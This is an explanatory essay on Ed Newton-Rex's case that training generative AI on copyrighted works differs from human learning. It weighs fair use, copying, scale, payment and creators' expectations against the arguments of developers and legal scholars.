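# Ed Newton-Rex's argument that AI training is not like human learning

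## The claim that AI training is like a person learning

Generative AI systems can produce text, images, music or video because they were trained on enormous numbers of existing works, most of them under copyright. Developers who train without permission often answer critics by arguing that people do much the same when they read, look and listen, and then make something of their own. Many writers, artists and musicians think the comparison is false, and the question bears on more than 50 lawsuits in the United States, by the count in Creative Commons' *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026).

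Ed Newton-Rex, one of the most persistent critics of the comparison between AI training and human learning, comes from the AI industry. A British composer, he founded Jukedeck, an early company that used AI to write music, and later ran the audio team at Stability AI, the developer best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned in 2023 over the company's position on copyright. His publisher's author page, Hachette Book Group's *Ed Newton-Rex*, now describes him as a campaigner for creators' rights. He also founded Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that certifies AI companies that get permission for the works they train on. He objects to unlicensed training, meaning training on copyrighted works without the rights holder's permission.

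### How developers train a model

Training starts with collecting works. Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that developers "scrape" the internet, using automated programs to go from page to page and save what they find, because no other source is large and varied enough. Disclosed training sets for leading language models grew from 2 trillion tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024. Developers of music models work the same way. In an article for Music Business Worldwide, Newton-Rex pointed to hints that Suno, a company whose software turns a written description into a finished song, might be training on copyrighted recordings without permission. In its answer to a lawsuit by the major record labels, Suno (2024) said it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, essentially every music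 file of reasonable quality on the open internet that wasn't behind a paywall or password.

Next, the company saves the work to its computers, which makes a copy of it, and prepares that copy for training. With text, software deletes duplicates, splits the words into tokens, replaces each token with a number and cuts the result into excerpts.

The model then has to make predictions. A language model is in effect a very long equation with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start as random values. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an example in which the model receives the excerpt "drink red wine with" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow, perhaps 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". For image generators, the developer commonly covers a picture with random noise, and the model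 has to reconstruct the original.

In the last step, an algorithm measures the difference between the prediction and the word that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Prediction and adjustment then repeat millions of times on other excerpts. The developer also tests the model on text held back from training, to check that it is learning general patterns that apply to new material. According to OpenAI, the model stores no particular excerpt during this process. The model does sometimes reproduce text, though rarely by the company's own figures, which show passages from the suing authors' books in at most seven in ten million ChatGPT conversation logs. Those passages were typically a few dozen words long.

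### What copyright controls

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy their work and distribute the copies. It does not cover the work's ideas, facts, genre or style. Any novelist may write short declarative sentences like Hemingway's, so long as the sentences are new. US law is even looser for sound recordings, and lets anyone record a new performance that imitates an existing one as closely as they like. Suno's lawyers note that this rule let Taylor Swift re-record her old albums when someone else owned the originals.

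A person who reads a borrowed book makes no copy and needs no defence. A developer who trains a model on the book does make one, and in the United States the usual defence is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors together:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is transformative, which means that it has a new purpose or character;
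- the nature of the copied work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones;
- how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the work or on its value, known as market harm.

### Two claims inside the comparison

The comparison with human learning combines two claims that need separate arguments. The process claim is that a model in training and a person studying are doing the same kind of thing. The treatment claim is that the law, or fairness, should handle them in the same way. Most people who use the comparison go straight from the first claim to the second. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended training on news articles in New Delhi in February 2026, he relied on fair use and added that "models can learn like people can learn", as NewsDrum reported. Suno also went from one claim to the other in a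 2024 statement about a child who listens to rock and then writes rock songs. RouteNote's *Suno admits it used copyrighted music (blames majors)* quotes the statement as saying that "learning is not infringing. It never has been, and it is not now."

Someone can defend equal treatment without taking a view on whether AI training and human learning are alike. Google scanned whole university libraries to build a searchable index of books, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that this was fair use, though a search index does not learn the way a student does. The law professor Matthew Sag has argued for more than a decade for a principle of non-expressive use, under which copying is lawful if it does not pass the author's expression on to a new audience. He defends AI training on that ground, and his defence would apply equally to a machine that had nothing in common with a brain. OpenAI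 makes a similar argument in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, where it calls training a "non-expressive analytical" use.

A critic can equally accept the process claim in full and still deny equal treatment, because the law does not excuse everything that people do in order to learn. The US Copyright Office noted in a report on AI training that fair use would not cover a person who copied all the books in a library in order to learn. In a similar real case, scientists at the oil company Texaco photocopied journal articles for their research, and an appeals court ruled in 1994 that this was not fair use. A critic might also argue that people are free to learn because they have minds to form and lives to lead, and that those reasons do not apply to a company's product, however it works inside.

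So anyone who defends AI training by comparing it to human learning has to say which features of human learning make it free, and then show that AI training shares them.

### The case for the comparison

OpenAI's court filing of September 2026 contains the most detailed version of this comparison by a developer. Its lawyers liken training to a student who takes a practice exam, marks it with an answer key, thinks about what she can learn from her mistakes and does better on the next one. The check on held-back text corresponds to the real exam, with questions she has never seen. The analogy fits the four steps well as a description of practice and feedback. It fits least well where the student "thinks", which stands for an arithmetical update to the parameters. OpenAI's lawyers call the likeness rough and do not base their legal defence on it. They argue that the use was transformative, showed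 ChatGPT users no meaningful portion of the books and did no harm that copyright recognises.

OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in the company's submission to the White House on AI policy that its models "learn from the works and extract patterns, linguistic structures, and contextual insights" (Lehane, 2025). Suno's lawyers wrote that "like a human musician" the company's product did not develop its abilities in a vacuum. They said it had studied how genres sound, how songs are built and harmonised, and the timbre of instruments and voices, none of which belongs to anyone. Udio, Suno's main rival, has defended itself in much the same terms, according to The Decoder.

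The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey developed a scholarly version of this idea before ChatGPT existed. In *Fair Learning* (2021), they observe that people often copy an author's expression when they want only the ideas underneath. The Texaco scientists, one of their examples, used a photocopier because it was the convenient way to get at the science. Lemley and Casey argue that most machine learning involves this sort of copying. A self-driving car's software needs photographs of stop signs to learn to recognise them, but has no use for the photographer's choice of lighting. A language model needs sentences to learn how people put words in order. Because copyright was never supposed to protect ideas or functions, they conclude that courts should consider the copier's purpose and lean towards fair use when the copier wanted something unprotected. They add that a training set may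 hold millions of works with thousands of owners, and since no developer could license them all, a right to refuse would in effect ban the training.

This argument is stronger than the one about the child with a guitar, because it is explicit about which feature is supposed to matter, the purpose of the copying, and the same test applies to people and machines. It also depends very little on the process claim. Lemley and Casey themselves say that humans and machines "radically diverge" in one respect, since machines are slow learners that need thousands, millions or even billions of examples.

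The argument is weakest where it assumes that a generator of prose or songs has no use for expression. The R Street Institute, a think tank that defends the comparison, reports that the Copyright Office doubts this assumption because language models absorb an author's choice of words and developers train image models on pictures for how they look. R Street replies that the purpose of training is still to find statistical patterns, and that readers do the same when they absorb grammar and plot structure from many books. Lemley and Casey anticipated this problem, writing that the fair use question should become "much tougher" if a developer trains a system to make a song in the style of Ariana Grande. In an interview with a16z, Altman guessed that society would settle on treating training as fair use, with some new arrangement for output that is in a particular creator's style or uses their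 characters.

Critics often reply that people learn without making copies, but some people do copy in order to learn. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI's position on training, cites Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. She copied protected text word for word and later published books in the same market as his. The government's lawyers think it absurd that she should have owed him anything for those books, and a federal judge reasoned similarly about readers who become writers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). Didion's example shows that verbatim copying can be part of learning. But she copied only a handful of stories, and R Street, though sympathetic to developers, accepts that machine learning differs from human learning mainly in speed and scale.

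Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (2026) that publication has always left anyone with lawful access to information free to read it, analyse it and build on it. Publishers can keep a work offline or behind a paywall, but once they release it, they have limited control over what readers do with it. Perault gives examples from before the internet: a publisher cannot enforce a notice in a book that forbids summaries, and in the early twentieth century the Supreme Court refused to let a publisher ban resale of a book for less than a dollar. Search engines also copied web pages without negotiating with every site. He sees no reason for this freedom to end when the reader uses a machine.

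a16z has money at stake because it invests in AI companies. The essay warns that licensing would weigh most heavily on start-ups, the kind of business a16z funds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit without that interest, reaches a similar conclusion. It writes that restrictive rights holders should not endanger "training and learning—by anyone", which it counts as a core principle of free expression.

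Perault's version is narrower than it first appears. It concerns a person who uses a machine to learn, whereas in training a company does the copying, before any user has asked a question. It also covers only lawful access. Perault says that a developer may not get round a paywall because it wants to "learn", and that condition seems to exclude some of what developers have done. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 partly on books from Library Genesis, a site that distributes pirated copies. Microsoft's lawyers argue that how a developer got its copy is incidental if the use is transformative, but that defence of training does not come from Perault's principle.

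In music, the comparison draws on a long history of imitation. *Artists must stop fearmongering*, a column in the London newspaper City AM by Robin Millar, a music company founder who supports copyright, points out that reference libraries are older than copyright law and that novelists, painters and musicologists have always studied past work, taken notes and produced something new. Millar expects the alarm over AI to fade as it did over drum machines in the 1980s and digital sampling in the 1990s. Drum machines did cause alarm, and Suno's lawyers cite a branch of the British Musicians' Union that voted to ban them from all recording and live work. Sampling is an awkward precedent for Millar, however, because record labels began routinely paying for samples after a US court ruled against the rapper Biz Markie in 1991. Millar also wants clear guidelines to make sure that artists are "compensated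 fairly", although nobody asks this of a child who listens to rock records.

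## How Newton-Rex argues that training is different

Newton-Rex's argument started with competition, and he took up the comparison with human learning only later. When he left Stability AI in November 2023, the company had recently told the US Copyright Office that AI development was a transformative and socially beneficial use of existing works, protected by fair use. In his resignation statement, which did not mention human learning, Newton-Rex (2023) replied that generative models can make works that compete with the ones they trained on. Because fair use counts market harm against the copier, he couldn't see how this copying qualified. Since fair use was not designed with generative AI in mind, he also objected on moral grounds, saying the practice was wrong in a society where creators rely on copyright for their living.

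Newton-Rex replied to the comparison about six months later in a post on X, which he was still reusing at the end of 2025, according to LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media accounts. He wrote that artists have learned from each other for centuries and expect it, but that this does not excuse training without permission. He gave the fullest spoken version of his argument in October 2024, at a TED conference in San Francisco. In that talk, *How AI Models Steal Creative Work*, Newton-Rex (2024) called it "preposterous" to claim that a model in training does what a human learner does, and that the two "should be treated the same".

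### How far he relies on the way models work

That sentence rejects both the process claim and the treatment claim, but in his talks and formal statements he says almost nothing about the process claim. He makes arguments based on how models work mainly in short exchanges on X. In October 2025, in posts that LunarCrush copied, he told one critic that AI companies were "blindly copying not reading". He listed some technical differences: developers clean and tokenize their data, which people don't do, and training works by minimising the error in the model's predictions.

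The same month, he urged his followers to answer the comparison with a clip of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, explaining that language models do not learn as people do. The clip does not quite fit the copyright dispute, because the part the post highlights is about reinforcement learning, in which a model works through a long problem and gets a single reward at the end. The dispute is mostly about an earlier stage, when the model learns to predict the text of books and articles.

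These differences are real, but none of them explains why a company should need permission. Newton-Rex's main objections would still apply if a company produced millions of songs with a system that learned exactly as a child does. Those objections are about the terms on which people publish and what happens to those people afterwards. He makes several of them together in a few sentences of the TED talk, and some are much stronger than others.

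### What creators expected

Newton-Rex's first argument is that creators expected other people, not machines, to learn from their work. The Copyright Alliance's *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* reproduces his fullest statement of this point. Everyone who wrote a book or a song, he says, "did so knowing that others would learn from it. That was priced in."

The phrase comes from finance, where a risk is priced in if a share's price already reflects it. A novelist knew that rivals would study her book and decided that publishing was worth it anyway. She could not have considered a machine that takes in nearly everything and produces competing work in bulk, because none existed. Newton-Rex concludes that the "social contract" covers human learning but has never covered AI training. He also used the term "social contract" at a copyright forum in Washington in 2025,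 where he called learning from other artists "baked in", according to Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*.

A use can't be wrong just because authors didn't expect it. Authors who published in 1950 did not expect Google to scan their books for a search index, and the courts allowed that. Expectations also change. A novelist who publishes in December 2026 knows that AI companies may train on her book, so the argument, read literally, applies only to older work.

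Newton-Rex could reply that expecting something is different from agreeing to it. A shopkeeper who budgets for shoplifting has not consented to it. There is also some evidence that publishers and creators seem to turn down the new bargain once they expect training. In the TED talk, Newton-Rex cited a study of 14,000 websites by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data. Among the sites most valuable for training, the share with restrictions rose from 3% to between 20% and 33% in one year. In Washington, he added that some creators had stopped publishing online altogether.

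But this reply depends on the creator's consent, and human learners don't need consent. A novelist who prints "rivals may not learn from this book" on the title page has no claim against a rival who learns from it anyway. So the social contract argument needs another reason why her refusal should count against an AI company but not against a person. Newton-Rex hints at one when he says that artists learn from *each other*. The novelist whose rivals study her once studied other novelists, and an AI company is not part of that exchange. He doesn't develop the idea, though, and looks for the reason elsewhere.

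### Payment, copies and refusal

Artists learn from other art, textbooks and lessons. Newton-Rex says that "you or someone else paid for" much of this, and that these payments support everyone who makes such things. On X he has added concerts and streaming subscriptions to the list. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025), a briefing from a British alliance of rights holders and some AI firms, extends the point to learning that is free to the learner, since somebody bought the books in the library and the paintings in the gallery.

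He does not rely heavily on this argument, and in the same October 2025 exchange he called payment beside the point. The argument is harder to make when an AI company does pay. In a February 2026 post that LunarCrush copied, Newton-Rex described how Anthropic, which had earlier trained on pirated books, spent tens of millions of dollars on used books, scanned them and pulped them. He complained that the company had found the one way of buying books that sends no money to authors. But a student who learns to write from second-hand paperbacks sends authors no money either. If paying for copies were the only difference between the student and Anthropic, buying the used books would have removed it.

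He based the distinction on copying instead of payment. He wrote that AI companies make copies that are subject to copyright law, while people who learn do not. *AI and copyright* (2025), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, records an example he gave British legislators from his former employer. To build the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, a separate organisation called LAION searched Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages, for image links. It then downloaded the image at each link, collecting 5 billion images. Companies may filter such a collection for size or quality, but he called the scraping "indiscriminate".

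In February 2026 Newton-Rex answered another user who had compared training to human learning by citing the Copyright Office's point that even a person may not copy a whole library to learn. This is his most direct legal answer, because it accepts that the same rule should apply to companies and people, and argues that the companies break it. It explains less well what is wrong with training. If engineers found a way to train a model on songs as they played, without saving any copy that the law recognises, Newton-Rex would hardly withdraw his objection, since the finished model could still take work from the musicians.

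He also says that companies scrape "often against creators' will", and in evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee he explained why it is hard for creators to refuse. As a choral composer, he sells sheet music. A choir buys it, performs it and perhaps broadcasts a recording without asking him first, so he never gets a chance to keep that recording out of a training set. He once ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, and fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did so. Newton-Rex thinks the rest missed the email or did not understand what it meant. His explanation is plausible, but an AI company might conclude that most creators don't mind, and the low opt-out rate alone is consistent with both.

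### Scale and competition

A person can read and write only so many books. In the passage that the Copyright Alliance quotes, Newton-Rex says that one AI system trained on the world's content could produce enough to replace demand for much of it, and that "no individual human can scale in this way". This adds much of what the social contract argument lacked. Creators could accept everyone learning from them because each person learned and produced work slowly.

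Newton-Rex said in his TED talk that, in October 2024, AI song generators were producing ten songs a second and image generators an estimated 2.5 million pictures a day. At those rates, they would produce about 315 million songs and more than 900 million images a year. A songwriter who finished a song every day for fifty years would write about 18,000 songs, as many as the generators would produce in half an hour.

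These are totals for services with many users, so they don't show what a single model produces on its own. They also count everything the software generates, including songs that the user plays once and deletes. Uploads to streaming services are a better guide to what reaches the public. In November 2025 Newton-Rex shared figures from the streaming service Deezer, which was receiving about 50,000 AI-generated songs a day, or 34% of all uploads. That is only about 6% of the number he had said people were generating a year earlier, but still far more than a group of human imitators would be likely to supply.

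Newton-Rex thinks scale matters because a model's output competes with the kind of work it was trained on. A model trained on short stories can write short stories, and one trained on the kind of music that television companies license can produce more of it. He thinks this competition is inevitable even when the results are imperfect, because the tools are so quick and easy to use, and he cites reports of lost work and income. He also stresses that AI developers are businesses. A company that wants to put a picture on merchandise or start a streaming service gets a licence, and he sees no reason for AI companies to be different when they already spend up to a billion dollars on a model.

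In January 2026 he made a new version of the competition argument, in a post that LunarCrush copied. The major AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. He argued that because writing novels and composing are intellectual tasks, a company that aims at AGI is by definition trying to compete with the people whose work it trained on, whether or not you think anyone will succeed. With this version he doesn't have to prove lost sales, but it relies on what a company hopes its product will do, while market harm in fair use law is about effects.

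A few days later he pointed to a document by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that had come out in the *Bartz* lawsuit. According to Newton-Rex, Amodei wrote that models would in the long run outcompete the people who created their training data, and that it would therefore be fair to share the profits with them.

### Three test cases

How much each of these differences matters becomes clearer when some of them are absent.

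The thriller writer David Baldacci, whose testimony the Copyright Alliance quotes, read everything by John Irving in college and says that none of his own novels reads remotely like one of Irving's. A more calculating writer might borrow all of Irving's books from a library, work out why readers love them and try to win those readers for himself. He would be competing with Irving for profit after paying nothing for the books, and Irving might well resent it. Newton-Rex's argument would still leave him free to do this, because novelists have always expected this kind of learning. Competition and profit therefore can't be enough to condemn a learner, even together. Unlike an AI developer, this writer can't do the same to thousands of novelists at once, and he doesn't need to copy the books.

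The second case is a non-profit organisation that trains a model on the same novels. Newton-Rex discussed a similar case when he told the Communications and Digital Committee about GPT-1, the first language model in the series that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it on 7,087 copyrighted, self-published books. As he described it, the model was neither commercial nor released, and he commented, "Maybe that is okay." He condemns the same kind of copying elsewhere, so he does not seem to think that copying settles the moral question.

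His remark doesn't make clear whether GPT-1 might have been acceptable because it made no profit or because it wasn't released. The second reason fits his argument better, because a charity that put a good novel-writing model online for free would compete with novelists at least as much as a company that charged for one. Companies also use non-profits' work. In the same evidence he called EleutherAI, a group that wanted researchers to have open datasets, "very admirable in many ways". But its dataset included nearly 200,000 pirated books, and Meta, Apple and Nvidia, among others, later used them. The public statement he launched alongside the TED talk also has no exception for non-profits. It calls unlicensed training of generative AI on creative works a major, unjust threat to creators' livelihoods, and it had nearly 50,000 signatures by the time of the Washington forum.

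AlphaFold provides the third case. It is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and its developers trained it on known protein structures from a public database, the Protein Data Bank. No biologist could study so many structures so quickly, and Newton-Rex has no complaint. He told the Washington forum that AlphaFold shows how AI can benefit science without creative works, as Publishers Weekly reported. When Google described a model that had helped to find a possible cancer treatment, he made the same point, and The Trichordist's *You Don’t Need to Steal Art to Cure Cancer* quotes him as saying that AI in science doesn't need "novels and pop songs". (The Trichordist, an artists' rights blog, goes further and claims that fluent language models don't need literature either.)

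So he does not object to machines learning on a scale that no person could match. AlphaFold is a fairly easy case, however, because it does not compete with novelists or musicians and did not use their work. A protein model trained without permission on copyrighted journal articles would be a harder case. It would take few readers from those articles, so the argument from competition would hardly apply. Yet Fairly Trained would refuse to certify the company, whatever the model was for. Newton-Rex's rule therefore covers more cases than his best reason for it, which is that companies use people's work to build something that competes with them on a scale no person could reach.

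### Licensing as the remedy

Newton-Rex concludes that AI companies should license their training data. In 2023 he called himself a supporter of generative AI, and in the TED talk he said that he was not arguing for a halt to all AI development, only that "the resources used to build generative AI should be paid for". He has since become less positive about the technology. In October 2025 he wrote on X that AI could clearly be a force for good but that this was much less true in the arts.

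Newton-Rex does not have a single licensing scheme in mind. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that the publisher HarperCollins has licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 per book, while his own team at Stability AI got 800,000 songs from one audio company in return for a share of revenue. By October 2024, Fairly Trained had certified 18 companies, including a developer whose language model used only licensed and public domain text.

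This is good evidence that some companies can license everything they use. It is weaker evidence for his claim that developers who license will end up with models "just as capable" as the others, because the examples in his talk were mostly specialised products such as voice and music generators. He admits that licensing is slower, and he told the committee about investors who turned down fairer companies because their rivals were getting the same material for free. If unlicensed training is unfair, it is unfair even if licensed models turn out somewhat worse.

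A model trained on licensed music can still compete with composers. A film-maker can use a track from the music generator that Newton-Rex's team built at Stability AI in place of a composer's. The composers in the licensed catalogue share in the revenue, and either they or their company agreed to this. A composer outside the catalogue may lose the same job, but she has no complaint under Newton-Rex's argument because nobody trained on her work.

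## Whether copying, scale and payment separate training from reading

A reader needs no licence to learn from a book, so Newton-Rex has to show that a developer who trains on the same book is doing something different. The easiest difference to prove is that the developer makes copies. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* supported him on this point in May 2025. The Office advises Congress but does not decide lawsuits, and it released the report as a "pre-publication" version. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use Amid Major Leadership Shakeup* (2025), the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office, the day before the release, and reportedly fired the Office's head the day after.

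### Perfect copies and imperfect memory

Meta and others told the Copyright Office that training resembles human learning. The Office replied that students are not allowed to copy whole libraries, and that people keep "only imperfect impressions" of what they read and hear, filtered through their own personalities and histories. Training, it said, involves perfect copies that software can analyse almost instantly, and the resulting model can create at "superhuman speed and scale".

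The part about memory compares what stays in a person's head with the files on a developer's servers, which are not quite equivalent. A novelist's books are perfect copies too, and a finished model, like the novelist's head, seems to hold mostly patterns. The law professor Robert Brauneis, whose work the Office cites, largely accepts this about finished models, though he notes evidence that they memorise more text word for word than people do.

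*Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024) gives a better explanation of why the copies matter. US copyright law is much stricter about fixed copies than about passing experience of a work. You can sing a song at home or read a borrowed novel without anyone's permission, but you can't photocopy the novel. Brauneis thinks this division makes sense only because people forget. If everyone could recall any page or painting almost perfectly after seeing it once, showing someone a book would be as good as giving them a copy, and Congress would hardly have left private showings unregulated.

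People also can't analyse a song thoroughly after one hearing. They have to replay it and stop at the difficult bits, so they need a copy or a stream they control. Congress has already taken this into account by setting different licensing rules for the same recording. An online radio service that chooses the songs can use a standard licence set by statute, while a service that plays whatever the listener asks for has to negotiate with the recording's owner.

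When developers argue that a model only "reads", Brauneis therefore asks whether a person could do as much by reading alone, with no copy to go back to. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-4 in three months on roughly 10 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 76,000 years. Image training involves extra copying, because the software makes a series of increasingly noisy versions of each picture. An improved method from 2021 used about fifty, and the original was typically still recognisable in more than half of them. These versions may be too short-lived to count as copies in law, but Brauneis takes them as evidence that the software analyses pictures so consistently that people could match it only with copies in front of them. If he is right, training is more like studying a recording than hearing a song on the radio, and people normally have to obtain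 the recording lawfully.

### The search engine precedent

Many defenders of training accept that developers make copies but answer that nobody reads them. Anthropic told the Copyright Office that it used works to analyse "statistical relationships between words and concepts", and that this had nothing to do with the works' expressive purpose. Oren Bracha, another law professor, argues that files no human sees are not copies in the legal sense. On this view, storing a book on a training server does its author almost no harm, because nobody reads it there.

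Search engines are the main precedent. They copy whole web pages so that software can index them, and copyright owners sued over this too. The EFF points out that courts found it fair use to copy works to understand, index and locate information. The novelist Cory Doctorow adds in his newsletter, Pluralistic, that the *Oxford English Dictionary* and the Internet Archive also depend on the freedom to collect and analyse everything without a licence. If it is lawful to analyse one book, it is hard to see why analysing a million would be unlawful. This is a good answer to objections based on scale alone. Google won its case after scanning millions of books, far more than anyone could read.

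But as Brauneis notes, the court looked at what Google's scans were for and whether they would hurt the market for the books. It did not decide that Google's computers were only reading. Someone who finds a phrase through Google Books usually still needs the book. Atkinson, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, adds in lecture slides on these cases that Google named the source, linked to a shop and let owners opt out.

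Companies have fared worse in court when their search tools served the same purpose as the original works. The Copyright Office cites the property site Zillow, which built a searchable database of full-size photographs. An appeals court ruled that the database was not transformative because the photographs were still used to show off rooms and houses.

A generative model could fall on either side of this line. The Copyright Office thinks that training on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, since copies of *The Big Sleep* have little in common with a model that translates emails and corrects grammar. It calls training on recordings to generate new recordings "at best, modestly transformative", because the results are meant for the same listeners. Using the same model to remove distortion from old recordings would be more transformative.

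The Office doubts that developers have no use for expression. It notes that language models train on passages hundreds of thousands of tokens long, enough to show how a writer arranges a whole document. Developers of image models could use footage from street-view cars if they only wanted to capture what the world looks like, but they often choose stock photography.

So the precedent protects copying on an enormous scale for some purposes. But scale can count more against AI training than against a search index, which helps readers find more books as it grows, because a larger training set can make a model better at producing the kind of work novelists sell.

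This is also why a difference of degree can matter to a legal rule. Lawmakers could leave reading free without deciding how much one reader should be free to learn, because nobody could read for more than a lifetime. Brauneis doesn't show what they would have chosen without that limit. They might have required payment for training, or they might have welcomed it as a cheap way to spread knowledge. He does show that developers can't simply assume they have a reader's freedom. They have to defend their copies under the fair use factors, as Google did.

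### Who pays for what people learn

Newton-Rex says that people, or someone on their behalf, pay for much of what they learn from. Brauneis has collected figures that support him. American households own an average of 114 books each, about 14 billion in total, and people lawfully bought the vast majority of them. Public libraries held 1.77 billion items in 2019, virtually all of them authorised copies that the libraries had bought. Advertisers pay for much of what people see for free. Daniel Jeffries, who defends AI training, wrote that New York Times journalists "did not pay the Hemingway estate" for learning to write short, sharp sentences. Brauneis replied that this was almost certainly false, because some of those journalists must have bought a Hemingway novel.

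Copying for teaching gets no general exemption either. Three academic publishers sued Georgia State University for giving its students copied excerpts from books. After more than ten years of litigation, a court found that 37 of the 48 excerpts were fair use and 11 were not. The university never tried to defend copying a whole book.

In his law review article *Unfair Learning* (2026), Atkinson tests the human-learning comparison for consistency by applying the arguments for treating AI training as fair use to people. He explains in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* that they fit people at least as well. For example, a woman who downloads a pirated novel, learns from it and writes her own transforms what she has read at least as much as a model does. She is also less likely to repeat a paragraph word for word, and she can't produce hundreds of novels a minute. Atkinson would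 excuse neither her copy nor the AI developer's. If learning excuses the developer's copy, it should also excuse hers, and nobody would need to pay for a book again. Excusing only the developer would give machines a privilege that people lack.

This is a strong objection to anyone who wants AI training and human learning treated equally, but it is weaker against Matthew Sag's defence of non-expressive use. The woman in the example gets the experience of reading the novel, which is what bookshops sell, without paying for it. No engineer at an AI company reads the training data for enjoyment, so a court could consistently forbid her download and allow the company's.

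Brauneis replies that copyright protects what a work teaches as well as the pleasure it gives. People can't learn from a novel without also reacting to it, so a rule that made learning free only when the learner feels nothing would put human authors at a disadvantage. A court could disagree with him about policy, but a developer who uses Sag's argument would still be relying on a difference between training and human learning rather than a similarity.

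The comparison can also be used against developers. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors against Meta, a group of law professors argued that if training is like learning, it serves a purpose that books already serve and so is not transformative. *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026), a study of how such comparisons influence judges, describes how the court rejected this argument. The judge thought that extracting statistical patterns was too different from reading for the comparison to help either side.

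The argument from payment also loses its force when a developer buys the books, as Anthropic eventually did. The blogger giovanh, who shares the worry about companies replacing artists, points out that copyright reserves only a few rights to the author, and learning is not one of them. The blogger concludes, much as Perault does, that companies may train on anything they can lawfully view, but not on pirated copies.

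The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* reasoned similarly. In a passage that Smit quotes, he wrote that people may have to pay to get a text, but that charging them each time they remember it or draw on it would be "unthinkable". Smit objects that the judge treated "AI learns" as a fact when it is a metaphor. The objection is fair, but the argument from payment still fails, because a company can pay for its books whether or not its models really learn.

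Brauneis gives the example of a young writer who makes an illegal copy of *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, learns from it and publishes *For Whom the Ringtone Rings*. The new novel earns a million dollars, and Hemingway's loses $500,000 in sales because schools assign the new one instead. If the two texts are not substantially similar, the owner of Hemingway's copyright can recover no more than the profit on one copy. The amount a human learner owes therefore doesn't depend on how much she earns from what she learned or how much the author loses.

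Brauneis wants developers who lose in court to pay more than this, and suggests a reasonable licence fee. His reason is that ChatGPT, which had an estimated 10 million paying subscribers in 2024, operates on a different economic scale from one writer's career. He may be right, but then the reason for the fee is scale rather than the fact that people pay for books.

### What creators could expect

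Much of the open web has no price, so a developer can't settle the matter by paying. Here Newton-Rex relies on the social contract, which Brauneis makes more concrete by asking why anyone puts work online for free. Some people want to win an argument, sell concert tickets or earn money from adverts. Others hope to be admired, or just want their friends to see what they are doing. All of these reasons depend on an audience that can react to the work, remember it and act on it. A model in training will never buy a concert ticket, but a student who studies a song for free may buy one next year, so creators were getting something in return even from people who learned without paying.

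The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Copyright & AI*, sees no problem in the same facts. The US Constitution allows copyright in order to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts", and Gwern treats that purpose as the only test. Gwern argues that nobody outside a small circle of enthusiasts expected generative models to get this good this quickly, so nobody can have held back a drawing or an article for fear of them. Everyone who published "had adequate incentive to do so, because they did so". Newton-Rex complains that creators could not see this coming, but Gwern concludes from the same point that it can't have discouraged them.

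This argument is hard to answer on Gwern's terms for works that already exist, but it would also justify almost any weakening of their copyright. If Congress abolished copyright in every existing book, no incentive would be lost by this reasoning, because those books have already been written. But future authors would have less reason to write, since people spend years on a book partly because they trust that the rules will still hold after it comes out.

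Whether unlicensed training breaks those rules is a separate question. Creators have turned out to have no veto over several unforeseen uses of their work, including Google's book scanning. In 1984 the Supreme Court let viewers record television programmes at home to watch later. Thirty years later an appeals court allowed a service that skipped the adverts on such recordings. Brauneis replies, correctly, that someone who skips the adverts still watches the show and may become a fan. Even so, the court let viewers skip the adverts that the broadcaster had counted on them watching in return for a free programme.

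Some creators deny that there was ever a bargain. Stephen Downes, a writer quoted in Belshaw's *Referencing an imaginary 'social contract' that is violated by AI*, doesn't mind AI companies crawling his site and says that sharing is "not based on any social contract". But he can only waive his own expectations. Creative Commons takes the opposite view, though it exists to help people share. Its *how to keep the internet human* (2026) argues that people rightly expect some limits on how others use work they post in public, and that without them people lose the instinct to share.

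There is some evidence for Newton-Rex's claim that some creators have stopped posting online. The claim also gives him a better reply to Gwern, because it concerns work that people have yet to publish. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of how creators try to keep AI crawlers out, artists commonly reported putting less work online and posting images at lower resolution. Of the 119 artists who had never heard of robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away, 75% said they would probably use it, and 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The technology writer Molly White has also noticed artists giving up their online galleries and others putting their work behind paywalls. Research described in Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* lends the claim some support too.

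None of this shows that people are making less art. A painter who closes her online gallery may paint as much as before but show her work to fewer people. The public still loses access to that work, and other artists lose the chance to learn from her. White thinks it is probably best if US law permits training, and she worries that barriers against crawlers also keep human readers out.

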